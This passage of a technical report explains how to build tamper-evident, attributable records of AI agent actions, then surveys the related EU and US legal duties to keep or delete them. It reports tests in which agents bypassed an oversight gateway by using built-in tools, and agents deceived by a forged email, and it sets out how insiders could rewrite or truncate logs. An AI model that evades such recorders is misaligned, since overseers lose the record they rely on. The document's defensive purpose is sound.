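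By default, Kodathala's gateway only gives permission, and the agent's program then makes the call. The gateway's log can show that it allowed a deletion but not that the deletion took place. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards the call itself, so it can also record the service's reply.

Keeping the evidence store on a separate machine adds little if the same people run both that machine and the agents' environment. CUSTOS treats administrators and even investigators as potentially hostile, and an administrator's rights over the agents' environment don't extend to the evidence store.

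### The contents of a record

Suppose copy 17 of the invoice agent deletes payment records at 14:07:12, as in the earlier example. A useful record of the deletion might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent instance and session | Copy 17, session 88 |
| Credential identifier | Hash of the token issued at 14:05:40 |
| Delegating person | The accounts clerk, in message 412 |
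| Policy decision | Allowed, under version 12 of the policy |
| Input | Delete the payment records for invoice 5531 |
| Result | Success, with the accounting service's reference number |
| Time and position | 14:07:12, record 3 |

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, requires most of these fields. It explicitly requires the specific agent instance, which the minimum audit record proposed by Kasselman and colleagues leaves open. AARM's list has no separate item for the credential identifier, which an investigator needs to match the record to the issuer's log. AARM also requires signed records of refused actions, which could show, for example, that copy 17 had tried to delete other records a few minutes earlier.

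The policy version matters because the meaning of an action can change. Oswal and Cadeddu's system lets customers define their own action types, so a record that names an action may be hard to interpret after someone edits the definition. The system keeps every policy version and notes in each record which one applied.

An operator can keep confidential data out of the log by recording a hash of the input instead of the input. The investigator then has to get the original input from somewhere else. A plain hash also protects short values poorly. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, but the operator then has to keep that value too.

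### Linking the records with hashes

If the recorder signed each record separately, an investigator could check the records that remained but might not notice a missing one. A hash chain makes each record depend on all the earlier ones. Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the *i*th record and H a hash function such as SHA-256. The recorder computes a chain value for each record:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>i</sub>)

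The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. The recorder stores each chain value beside its record and signs it.

Suppose copy 17 read email 88, a forgery, and somebody tries to hide this by changing the second of three records to "email 12". The table uses short invented hashes because real SHA-256 values have 64 characters.

| Record | Original content | Original chain value | Chain value after the change |
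|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:06:12, copy 17 opens invoice 5531 | `a3f1` | `a3f1` |
| 2 | 14:06:50, copy 17 reads email 88 | `7c09` | `e52b` |
| 3 | 14:07:12, copy 17 deletes payment records | `18d6` | `90ac` |

An investigator who recomputes the second value gets `e52b`, which doesn't match the stored `7c09`. If the culprit has replaced the stored value too, the mismatch moves to record 3, because the recorder computed `18d6` from `7c09`. The culprit can also replace that value, since anybody can compute a hash. All three records then agree, but the chain now ends in `90ac`, which doesn't match the `18d6` that the recorder signed.

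Anyone who wants to rewrite a signed log undetected needs the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both their database and signing service could rewrite the ledger and sign it again. Only somebody who had exported an earlier copy would have evidence of the rewrite. Kodathala's log has the same weakness unless somebody outside the gateway holds its latest chain value.

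### Erasing keys to protect earlier records

If a recorder uses one signing key all year, an intruder who steals the key can rewrite the whole year's log. Forward-secure logging prevents this by changing the key often and erasing each old one.

*EmLog* (2017) summarises an early design by Schneier and Kelsey. The recorder and a trusted verifier start with the same secret key, *k*<sub>1</sub>. The recorder uses the current key to compute a check code for each record, and then replaces the key with its own hash:

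*k*<sub>i+1</sub> = H(*k*<sub>i</sub>)

A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the deletion of payment records is entry 480, and an intruder takes over the recorder when it is using *k*<sub>500</sub>. The intruder can compute *k*<sub>501</sub> and forge any later entry, but can't recover *k*<sub>480</sub>, so any change to entry 480 would be detectable.

The verifier still has *k*<sub>1</sub> and can compute every later key from it, so it can check the whole log but also forge it. Holt's Logcrypt, also covered in *EmLog*, adds public-key signatures so that outsiders can check where entries came from without holding a secret.

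Rotating the recorder's signing keys strengthens the evidence, as it does with SPIRE's, if the recorder erases its old private keys and someone archives the matching public keys.

### Deleting the newest records

If the culprit deletes record 3 from the example, records 1 and 2 still match their chain values and signatures, and copy 17 appears to have done nothing after reading the email. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains that forward security doesn't reveal such a deletion either, because every remaining entry is genuine.

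Some designs add a single code that covers the whole log. The recorder updates this code with each new entry and erases the previous version, so an intruder who arrives later can't produce a valid code for a shorter log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) claims that its design, Nitro, fully protects against such deletions. This protects against an outsider who breaks in after the event, but not necessarily against an operator who has controlled the recorder from the start and could have saved an old code or old keys.

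A machine that crashes may lose log entries it hasn't yet written to disk, so an intruder can delete the newest entries, crash the machine and make the loss look accidental. According to the 2019 paper, earlier researchers had found every existing secure logging system vulnerable to this attack.

An outside anchor makes the deletion detectable. For example, the recorder sends the number of records and the latest chain value every minute to a party that the operator doesn't control. At 14:08:00, that party receives "3 records, `18d6`". If the log later contains only two records, the investigator can tell that one is missing. The investigator can't recover it from the anchor, but could recover it from a full copy held by the outside party.

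Anything the recorder writes after the latest anchor is unprotected until the next one. With one anchor a minute, a culprit who deleted record 3 at 14:07:30 could escape detection. Anchoring more often shortens this gap. The outside party should also raise an alarm if an expected anchor doesn't arrive, since otherwise the culprit could disconnect the recorder.

The anchors can go to more than one organisation. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging design for smart devices in which a device's users request a receipt for each log entry and many auditors collect the receipts. The design needs at least one honest auditor who sees every receipt.

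### Timestamps from an independent authority

The outside party also has to establish when a record existed. This is usually done with the IETF's RFC 3161 standard, under which the recorder sends a hash to a timestamping authority that adds the time and signs the result. The authority never sees the record itself. Sigstore's *Timestamps* recommends timestamping the signature instead of the signed content, because this shows that the signature existed by that time.

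Anyone can run such an authority. A timestamp from one that the agent's operator runs would do little to rule out backdating.

A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the record could be older. To limit how much older, the recorder can add each timestamp it receives to the next record. If record 3 contains the authority's signed reply from 14:07:00, and the authority stamps record 3 at 14:08:00, the recorder must have finished record 3 between those two times.

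Timestamps also become unreliable over time, because the authority's certificate will expire and the hash function or signature method may become unsafe. Under RFC 4998, an IETF standard for long-term archives, the archive obtains a new timestamp before this happens, covering both the data and the old timestamp. If the hash function is weakening, the archive must first hash the original data again with a stronger one. A company that expects a lawsuit to last ten years therefore has to renew its timestamps as needed during that time, as well as store the files.

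### How Sigstore keeps expired certificates checkable

Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, uses keys that exist for minutes to make signatures that people can check years later. Sigstore's *Security model* and its page on timestamps describe the main steps.

1. The signing program generates a key pair in memory. The private key never goes to disk.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub. An automated system can use a SPIFFE SVID instead.
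3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity. Sigstore gives these certificates a lifetime of ten minutes.
4. The program signs the software and obtains a timestamp for the signature.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log, and can then discard the private key.

Suppose the certificate was valid from 10:00 to 10:10 and the timestamp is 10:03. Somebody who downloads the software three years later checks the signature, the certificate, and that 10:03 falls within those ten minutes. A thief who obtained the private key the next day could still sign a malicious program, but couldn't get a genuine timestamp from those ten minutes.

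The public log lets people detect fraudulently obtained certificates. Such logs usually arrange entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root value covers everything. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator provides only the hashes along the path from that entry to the root. This proof contains three hashes for a log with eight entries and about 30 for a log with a billion.

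A fraudulent log entry is useful as evidence only if someone looks for it. Sigstore warns that misbehaviour may go undetected if no outsiders monitor the logs. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a monitoring program that alerts developers when someone signs software under their identity.

Sigstore's history shows why the time should come from a separate party. According to its newer page on timestamps, the first version of Rekor, Sigstore's log, took the time from its own clock and didn't include it in the data that the Merkle tree protected, so the operator could have changed it without detection. This contradicts Sigstore's 2022 security documentation, which states that nobody can tamper with the log's timestamps later. With version 2, the signing program gets its timestamp from a separate authority.

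Users must also keep their own evidence. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* advises them to save the proof they receive when they add an entry. Sigstore periodically starts a new log and freezes the old one, and it plans to eventually shut down the instance it started in 2025.

### From software releases to agent actions

An investigator could check an expired SVID in the same way, but an agent's SVID normally leaves no signature on the action itself. The recorder, or the agent's program, would have to sign a record of each action and get it timestamped.

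Sigstore also benefits from people checking software before they install it. They can refuse a program whose signature isn't in the log, so developers have a reason to put it there. To create the same incentive for agents, the accounting service would have to refuse any request that came without a record. Anybody can also hash a copy of the software later and compare the result with the log. An agent's change to an account number leaves no file to compare, so a later check can show only that the record hasn't changed.

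Agents may also produce many more entries than software releases do. A project may publish a release every few weeks, while forty invoice agents may take thousands of actions a day. Rekor's second version takes a few seconds to accept an entry, which would be too slow if an agent had to wait each time. Publishing only the latest chain value once a minute would produce 1,440 entries a day, regardless of the number of actions. It would also reveal much less about the company than publishing an entry for every action.

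Even a perfectly preserved signature identifies one copy of the agent only if the SPIFFE ID or the record itself does.

### A general standard for transparency logs

The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has extended the idea beyond certificates. The IETF published the group's basic design in June 2026 as *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. If the signature is valid and the statement meets the service's admission rules, the service adds it to a log and returns a receipt, which anyone can check without contacting the service. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, specifies the receipt's format.

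The log must be append-only, so nobody can change, remove or reorder statements. The service must also show the same log to everyone. Otherwise it could show the deletion to the accounting company and hide it from an investigator. The statement can be encrypted or contain only a hash, which would suit confidential agent actions.

A SCITT service must record its admission rules and the root keys it trusts in its own log, and give auditors enough information to repeat its original checks. An auditor can therefore establish which keys the service trusted on 2 March, even if it has since replaced them. Logging keys this way would help with the problem described earlier, that SPIFFE trust bundles have no history.

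Birkholz and colleagues wrote their design for software supply chains but say it also works for other supply chains. They say transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", but makes them accountable. The SCITT group has not adopted a version for agent actions. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents by individuals, more than a dozen of them about AI agents. Many overlap, so an operator who builds on one today may have to change formats later.

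### Archiving keys and documenting access

The archive needs to contain the signed records, the recorder's public keys, the timestamping authority's certificates, and the trust bundles and issuance records described earlier.

Custody continues after the incident, when investigators begin to copy and examine the records. Suppose an employee called Ana exports the log on 25 May. A custody record could include:

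- the hash of the exported file, and the anchor that Ana checked it against
- who approved the export, and for what purpose
- when Ana gave a copy to an outside expert, with both signatures
- the hash that the expert computed on receiving it
- every later copy or reading of the file, and where the original is

If the two hashes match, the file didn't change in transit. The custody record needs the same protection as the log, or someone could remove an incriminating entry, such as one showing unapproved access to the archive. The recorder can add custody entries to the same hash chain and anchor them the same way.

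Some data may have to be deleted during this time, which would normally break the chain. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the confidential parts of each entry and can clear them later while leaving the entry in place. The investigator can still verify the rest of the log but can no longer read what the agent sent.

### Proposals for signed agent records

Several designs from 2026 apply these methods to agents. They differ most in who signs.

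#### Signing by the receiving service

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service the agent calls should sign the receipt. After changing the bank details, the accounting service would sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a transparency log. The owner's encryption key is in the agent's signed token, so an intruder can't substitute a different key. Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt.

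Rotation makes these receipts harder to find, because the owner looks them up by the hash of the token the agent used. If the company doesn't keep the hash of every short-lived token, it can't find all the receipts, even though they still exist. The receipts contain only hashes of the inputs and outputs, so somebody also has to keep the originals.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. These times exclude network delay because Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine. Each receipt is 467 bytes. The design specifies Rekor as its first log, but Rekor's second version no longer accepts the receipts' signature format as an entry type and has no search index. Figuera puts adoption by services in 2026 at zero and notes that services have no inherent reason to take part.

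#### Signing each delegation

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a token that gains a signed block each time an agent delegates work. The clerk, or a system acting for the clerk, signs the first block, which sets out the permissions. The invoice agent then adds a signed block that names the sub-agent, the purpose and any narrower permissions. A block that widens the permissions fails verification. By contrast, an OAuth token with nested `act` claims gives the investigator only the authorisation server's signature for the whole history.

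The agent that does the work may add a final block with a hash of the result. Because this block is optional and self-reported, an investigator can be more confident about who delegated the task than about what happened next.

#### Signing by hardware

An intruder can also replace the underlying software. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a correctly issued SVID while running a compromised model. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip, or a protected area of a processor, that measures the software as it loads and signs the measurements. An investigator can compare the signed measurements with the values for the approved software.

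Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ties such a measurement to an action record. The chip's signature covers its measurements, a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh random value from the party doing the checking. Sokolov tried four cases:

- The approved software with a fresh random value passed.
- A changed model measurement produced a mismatch.
- An old signature failed because it contained the wrong random value.
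- A false outcome failed because its hash didn't match the signed one.

The experiment used an emulated chip, an invented action record and a stand-in value for the model, so it shows only that the steps fit together. Even with real hardware, the investigator would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A successful check also wouldn't show that the model would give the same answer again, because many models' outputs are partly random.

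*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses protected hardware to sign a hash of each user input together with the agent's response. This proves that the response passed through a known safety filter and keeps the agent's design private.

Attesting every action can be slow. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, reports that a remote hardware check takes 200 milliseconds or more, and proposes running it once per period, for example every 60 seconds. At that interval, the latest hardware check available to an investigator could be up to 60 seconds older than the action.

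#### What the tests covered

| Proposal | Who signs | What the researchers tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodathala | A gateway, with a shared-key code | Attacks on 15 language models | Up to 0.03 milliseconds per decision |
| Oswal and Cadeddu | The vendor's control system | Private pilots, with no evaluation | A check before every action |
| Prakash | Each party that delegates | 600 attack attempts, all of which failed, and a deployment with several agents | 2.35 milliseconds in that deployment, 0.086% of the total time |
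| Figuera | The receiving service | Speed on a laptop, with a simulated log | 0.45 milliseconds per receipt |
| Sokolov | A security chip | Four cases on an emulated chip | None reported |
| Sharma | Software in protected hardware | A mathematical model with 324 distinct states | A target of under 1 millisecond |

Signing seems to add little time compared with the seconds a language model may take to answer. Storage, network delays and persuading other companies to take part are likely to be greater burdens. The tests mostly measure speed and resistance to attack, so they provide little evidence of whether an investigator could reconstruct a real incident from the records.

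### Where a signed chain fails

A recorder will sign a record of an agent's action even if the agent was deceived. If a forged email persuades the invoice agent to change an account number, every signature and permission can still be valid. In Sharma's example, a system that recommends medicine doses checks that an action has an allowed form, and it signs a harmful action of that form "with a clean compliance record". A recorder can also receive false data about what a tool did, as some of the July 2026 transcripts show.

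The recorder also has to capture the action. Kodathala tested two agent programs that had access to a gateway but kept their built-in tools for running commands, using files and browsing the web. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Operators therefore have to disable such tools or block their network access. They can also keep the credentials in the gateway, which adds them to a request only after approving it.

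Short-lived credentials can help reveal an action that bypassed the recorder. If the issuer gives out a new token for each approved task, an investigator can compare the logs of the issuer, the recorder and the accounting service. A token that the accounting service accepted but that is absent from the recorder's log points to a missing record. A single key used all year would not allow this cross-check.

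Receipts from services can be missing too. An agent that never calls a participating service produces none, and an empty log looks the same whether the agent was idle or working elsewhere. A log operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would verify. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, publishing receipts in several logs, or requiring the operator to sign a statement that the answer is complete. Oswal and Cadeddu once got completeness wrong in their own export, and now mark a set of records as incomplete unless their software can establish that it is complete.

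Figuera proposes giving each stolen signing key a cut-off date and rejecting any of its receipts that entered the log on or after that date. If a thief took the accounting service's key on 2 March and the service noticed on 25 May, a cut-off of 25 May would leave twelve weeks of possible forgeries in place, while a cut-off of 2 March would also reject the genuine receipts from those weeks. Independent copies of the transactions could help to distinguish the forgeries from the genuine receipts. The rule also depends on the log's own time, so a separate timestamping authority would be safer than the first version of Rekor.

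These protections mean little if one company runs the agent, the recorder, the timestamping authority and the archive, because that company could create a false history with correct hashes and valid signatures. The invoice company could make this much harder by having the accounting service sign receipts, using an outside timestamping authority and sending a daily copy of the log to its auditor. It would then need the help of all three to falsify the record of what happened at 14:07:12.

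## Legal duties to keep records and reasons to delete them

A hash chain protects only the records that a company keeps. The company's duty to keep them depends on what its agent does, where the company operates and whether it has reason to expect a dispute. Data-protection law may also require the company to delete some of them.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They probably don't cover an agent that handles invoices. Suppose instead that a company runs forty copies of a recruitment agent, and one rejects every applicant from a certain region.

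Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring its operation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, but not which copy of the software ran.

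A log that records only "recruitment agent" and the rejected applicant might therefore comply. A regulator could object that Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and that nobody can trace the behaviour of forty copies without telling them apart. The objection is reasonable, particularly for copies that keep a memory between tasks, but the text doesn't settle it.

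Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Providers are the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, according to Flux Point Studios, a software vendor. That documentation can show which version was on sale but not which copy acted.

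These minimums cover logs that the AI system generates. An issuance record comes from an identity server, which the company may use for all its software, so it's doubtful that the server counts as part of the recruitment agent. A company could keep the agent's log, including token identifiers, for six months but delete after 30 days the only record of which copy of the agent had each token. It can avoid this by having the agent's program log its container and session with every action, because the six-month minimum would then cover the records that link each action to a copy of the agent.

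### Start dates after the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed all three articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

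Sources disagree about when Article 73, which covers incident reports, starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives the postponed dates. The amended text supports the earlier date, since the postponement covers three sections of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The difference is probably small in practice, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and Article 73 has little to cover until they apply.

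### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The recruitment agent's discrimination could qualify.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets shorter limits of 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the causal link concerns the AI system as a whole, a provider can file a complete report without knowing which of the forty copies was responsible.

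Under Article 73(6) of the AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "altering" broadly. Relevant factors include configuration changes to components involved in the incident, disabling monitoring tools, and modifying log files in a way that affects the ability to reconstruct the sequence of events.

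Under that interpretation, shutting down the copy responsible for the incident and starting a clean one could be an alteration. Article 73 requires the provider to notify the authorities but not to get their permission, so a provider can freeze the copy and notify them before going further. Routine deletion of issuance records is harder to classify because it affects reconstruction of the incident but isn't part of an investigation, and the deployer or an outside identity company may control the log. Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft, although Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by August 2025.

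The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties. A voluntary code for them includes commitments to track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These commitments could cover an internal evaluation, but documenting an incident doesn't necessarily involve keeping a credential's issuance record.

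### Logs as evidence in US courts

US evidence rules determine what a party has to show before a court will consider a log, but they don't require anyone to keep one. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), the party needs enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the party claims it is. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, calls this a low standard. One way to meet it, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the system that produced the log and show that it produces accurate results.

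Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying at trial. Rule 902(14) does the same for copied data, which an expert can check by comparing hashes. In the earlier case of copy 17, which deleted payment records, one engineer could certify how the issuer's server logs tokens, and another that the exported file matches the original.

None of these rules requires a hash chain or an outside timestamp. They become useful if the other side disputes the log, because a certificate under Rule 902(13) doesn't prevent an objection that the information is unreliable. Srinivasan and Paramadilok link the properties of their evidence system to the rules on authentication but note that admissibility depends on the case. A court can admit an authentic log that names only the agent's role, but admitting it doesn't establish which copy of the agent acted.

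#### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 would set a higher standard for some machine output. A party that offered AI output without an expert witness would have to show that it was reliable, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. An entry recording that copy 17 received a token at 14:05:40 is not an expert conclusion, so the rule shouldn't affect it. The rule could affect an AI analyst's finding that a certain run wrote a certain message. Investigators used such findings to trace much of the July 2026 intrusion.

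The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, objected that the first version of the rule could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the advisory committee declined to advance the rule. It prepared a redraft that covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence.

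The note to the redraft would have courts consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company that deletes its agents' inputs might therefore find it harder to use the agents' conclusions in court, although the rule wouldn't forbid the deletion.

Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the rule more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

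The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on deepfakes, 901(c). The rule covers text as well as images and sound, so it could apply to a log fabricated with a language model. The challenger would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The company would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic, and a copy of the chain value held by an outside party would be much better evidence than an engineer's testimony.

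### State reporting laws and voluntary standards

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. A company that only uses an invoice agent has no duty under either law.

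The definitions of an incident are also narrow. In California, for example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Californian report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can supply all of this without identifying an agent instance, and reporting an incident does not by itself preserve the logs of it.

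Voluntary work addresses the problem more directly. In February 2026, NIST asked the public about agent identity, including auditing and non-repudiation (the ability to prove to an outsider that a certain party took an action). That month it also started a wider initiative on agent standards, which Sharma describes as covering authentication, authorisation and identity management. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Such documents may influence what a court or regulator later regards as reasonable care.

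### Routine deletion before and after a complaint

For most companies in the United States, the main duty to keep records will come from the prospect of a lawsuit. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies to electronic information that a party should have preserved for current or foreseeable litigation. A court can act under the rule only if the information was lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace it.

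The invoice agent changed a supplier's bank details on 2 March. The issuer keeps its log for 30 days, so it deletes the entry for that day's token on 1 April. The company's duties depend on when the supplier complains.

| Duty | Complaint on 25 May, after the deletion | Complaint on 23 March, before the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 37(e) | Ordinarily no breach, because on 1 April the company had no reason to expect a lawsuit | The company must take reasonable steps to stop the deletion once it can anticipate a lawsuit |
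| AI Act retention, if the agent were high-risk and the entry counted as part of its log | Breach, because 30 days is less than six months | The same breach |
| Article 73, if this were a serious incident with a high-risk system | No duty on 1 April, because nobody was aware of the incident | The provider must report, but whether it must also stop a routine deletion is unclear |

A letter from the supplier's lawyer almost certainly makes a lawsuit foreseeable, but a complaint about one missing payment may not. The company would still be wise to act on the first complaint, because it then has nine days to save the entry.

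If the company lets the deletion run, the court will ask whether other records can replace the lost entry. The agent's own log may identify the copy, or somebody may have a backup. If nothing can replace the entry and its loss harms the supplier's case, the court can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the supplier present evidence about the deletion. The court can tell the jury to presume that the entry was unfavourable to the company only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the supplier of it. Carelessness, such as forgetting to switch off a scheduled deletion, doesn't meet that test.

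The supplier may also struggle to show any harm from losing this entry. The company is probably legally responsible for all forty copies, so the supplier can win without knowing which one acted. The entry would matter more if the company sued its software vendor, because the two might disagree about whether a defect or a forged email caused the change. To settle that, they would need the conversation from the copy that made the change.

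Another gap in Rule 37(e) is that it covers only information that existed and was lost, so a company that never recorded which copy had which token has nothing to preserve. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise logging less. Article 12 is better here because it requires high-risk systems to create logs.

### Reasons to delete

An agent's records can contain a lot of personal data. The recruitment agent reads CVs, which may mention illnesses or family circumstances, and the invoice agent reads whatever people put in their emails. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs it for a stated purpose, and the AI Act leaves that rule in force. The six-month minimum therefore doesn't justify keeping every prompt for years. Flux Point Studios recommends logging only what Article 12's three purposes require and replacing names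 with pseudonyms where possible.

Security is a good reason to keep complete tokens out of logs, because a thief can use any that are still valid. That reason doesn't apply to token identifiers, which nobody can use to log in.

Detailed attribution can also become surveillance of employees. Once a record links a container number to the accounts clerk who gave the instruction at 09:02 and approved the result at 09:47, a manager can use it to measure how fast the clerk works or when the clerk takes breaks. The AI Act lets EU countries adopt stronger protections for workers whose employers use AI, so a log that is lawful in one country may need changes in another.

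Cost is a good argument against keeping transcripts and saved memory, which can be thousands of times larger than issuance records and also cost money to search. It is a poor argument against keeping issuance records, because they are cheap to store.

The reasons to delete records apply mostly to the content of an agent's work. The link from an action to a copy needs only short identifiers, so a company can delete most of the content early and still keep that link.

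### Ways to keep less

#### Identifiers and keyed hashes

An operator can log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token. A plain hash is safe for tokens, but it protects people's names and account numbers poorly. For example, anyone with the staff list can hash every email address and see which one matches the logged hash.

A keyed hash prevents this by computing the pseudonym from the address and a secret key, so the staff list is useless without the key. If the company changes the key every month, nobody can follow the clerk from March to April without both keys. Destroying the March key makes that month's pseudonyms very hard to trace back.

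Keyed hashes can't link logs from different organisations unless the organisations share the key. If the issuer and the accounting service hashed the same token with different keys, the investigator couldn't match their entries. The simplest arrangement is to use ordinary identifiers for tokens and keyed hashes for people. Under the GDPR, pseudonyms still count as personal data as long as somebody can reverse them.

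#### Separate key holders

The company can encrypt prompts and split the decryption key so that each half reveals nothing alone. The security team might hold one half and an employee representative the other, so they would have to act together to read the clerk's conversations after an incident. The company needs a sealed backup of both halves, because losing either one would make the evidence permanently unreadable.

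Using a separate key for each conversation also helps with deletion. If a job applicant is entitled to have their data erased, the company can destroy the key to that one conversation without breaking the hash chain.

#### Different periods for different records

An operator of an agent outside the high-risk rules might choose periods like these.

| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tokens | Not kept | An identifier is enough to join the logs |
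| Issuance records, with container and session numbers | Two years | Small, with little personal data |
| Pseudonyms of the people who gave instructions | Six months | Needed to establish who delegated a task, but open to misuse |
| Prompts, emails and tool results, encrypted | Six months | Needed to explain an action, but the most private |
| Saved memory | Until the investigation ends | May contain working credentials |

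Keeping the encrypted prompts for six months would have covered the discovery delays of up to 120 days in the 2026 incidents described earlier. If an operator discovered an incident after a year, an investigator could still identify the copy and the session, but could not tell what the agent had read or who had instructed it. An operator that tends to discover incidents late, for example at an annual audit, would need to keep the prompts longer.

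#### Legal holds

A legal hold suspends the deletion of records that may matter in a dispute. It makes short retention periods much safer, but only if somebody orders it before the records expire. For the supplier's complaint of 23 March, the hold should cover the conversations and the issuer's and accounting service's logs from 2 March, the agent's registration entry and the archived public keys. If other companies run the issuer or the accounting service, the company has to ask them to preserve their logs, since its hold doesn't bind them.

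Many log systems delete everything older than a set age and can't exempt individual entries. The company can copy the day's entries to separate storage instead. A full day of issuance records takes only about six megabytes.

The conversations need a narrower hold. The company has to keep all 1,000 of that day's email threads at first, because it doesn't know which copy acted. Once it identifies the copy from the issuance record, it can usually release the threads that the other 39 copies handled, unless the supplier disputes the identification.
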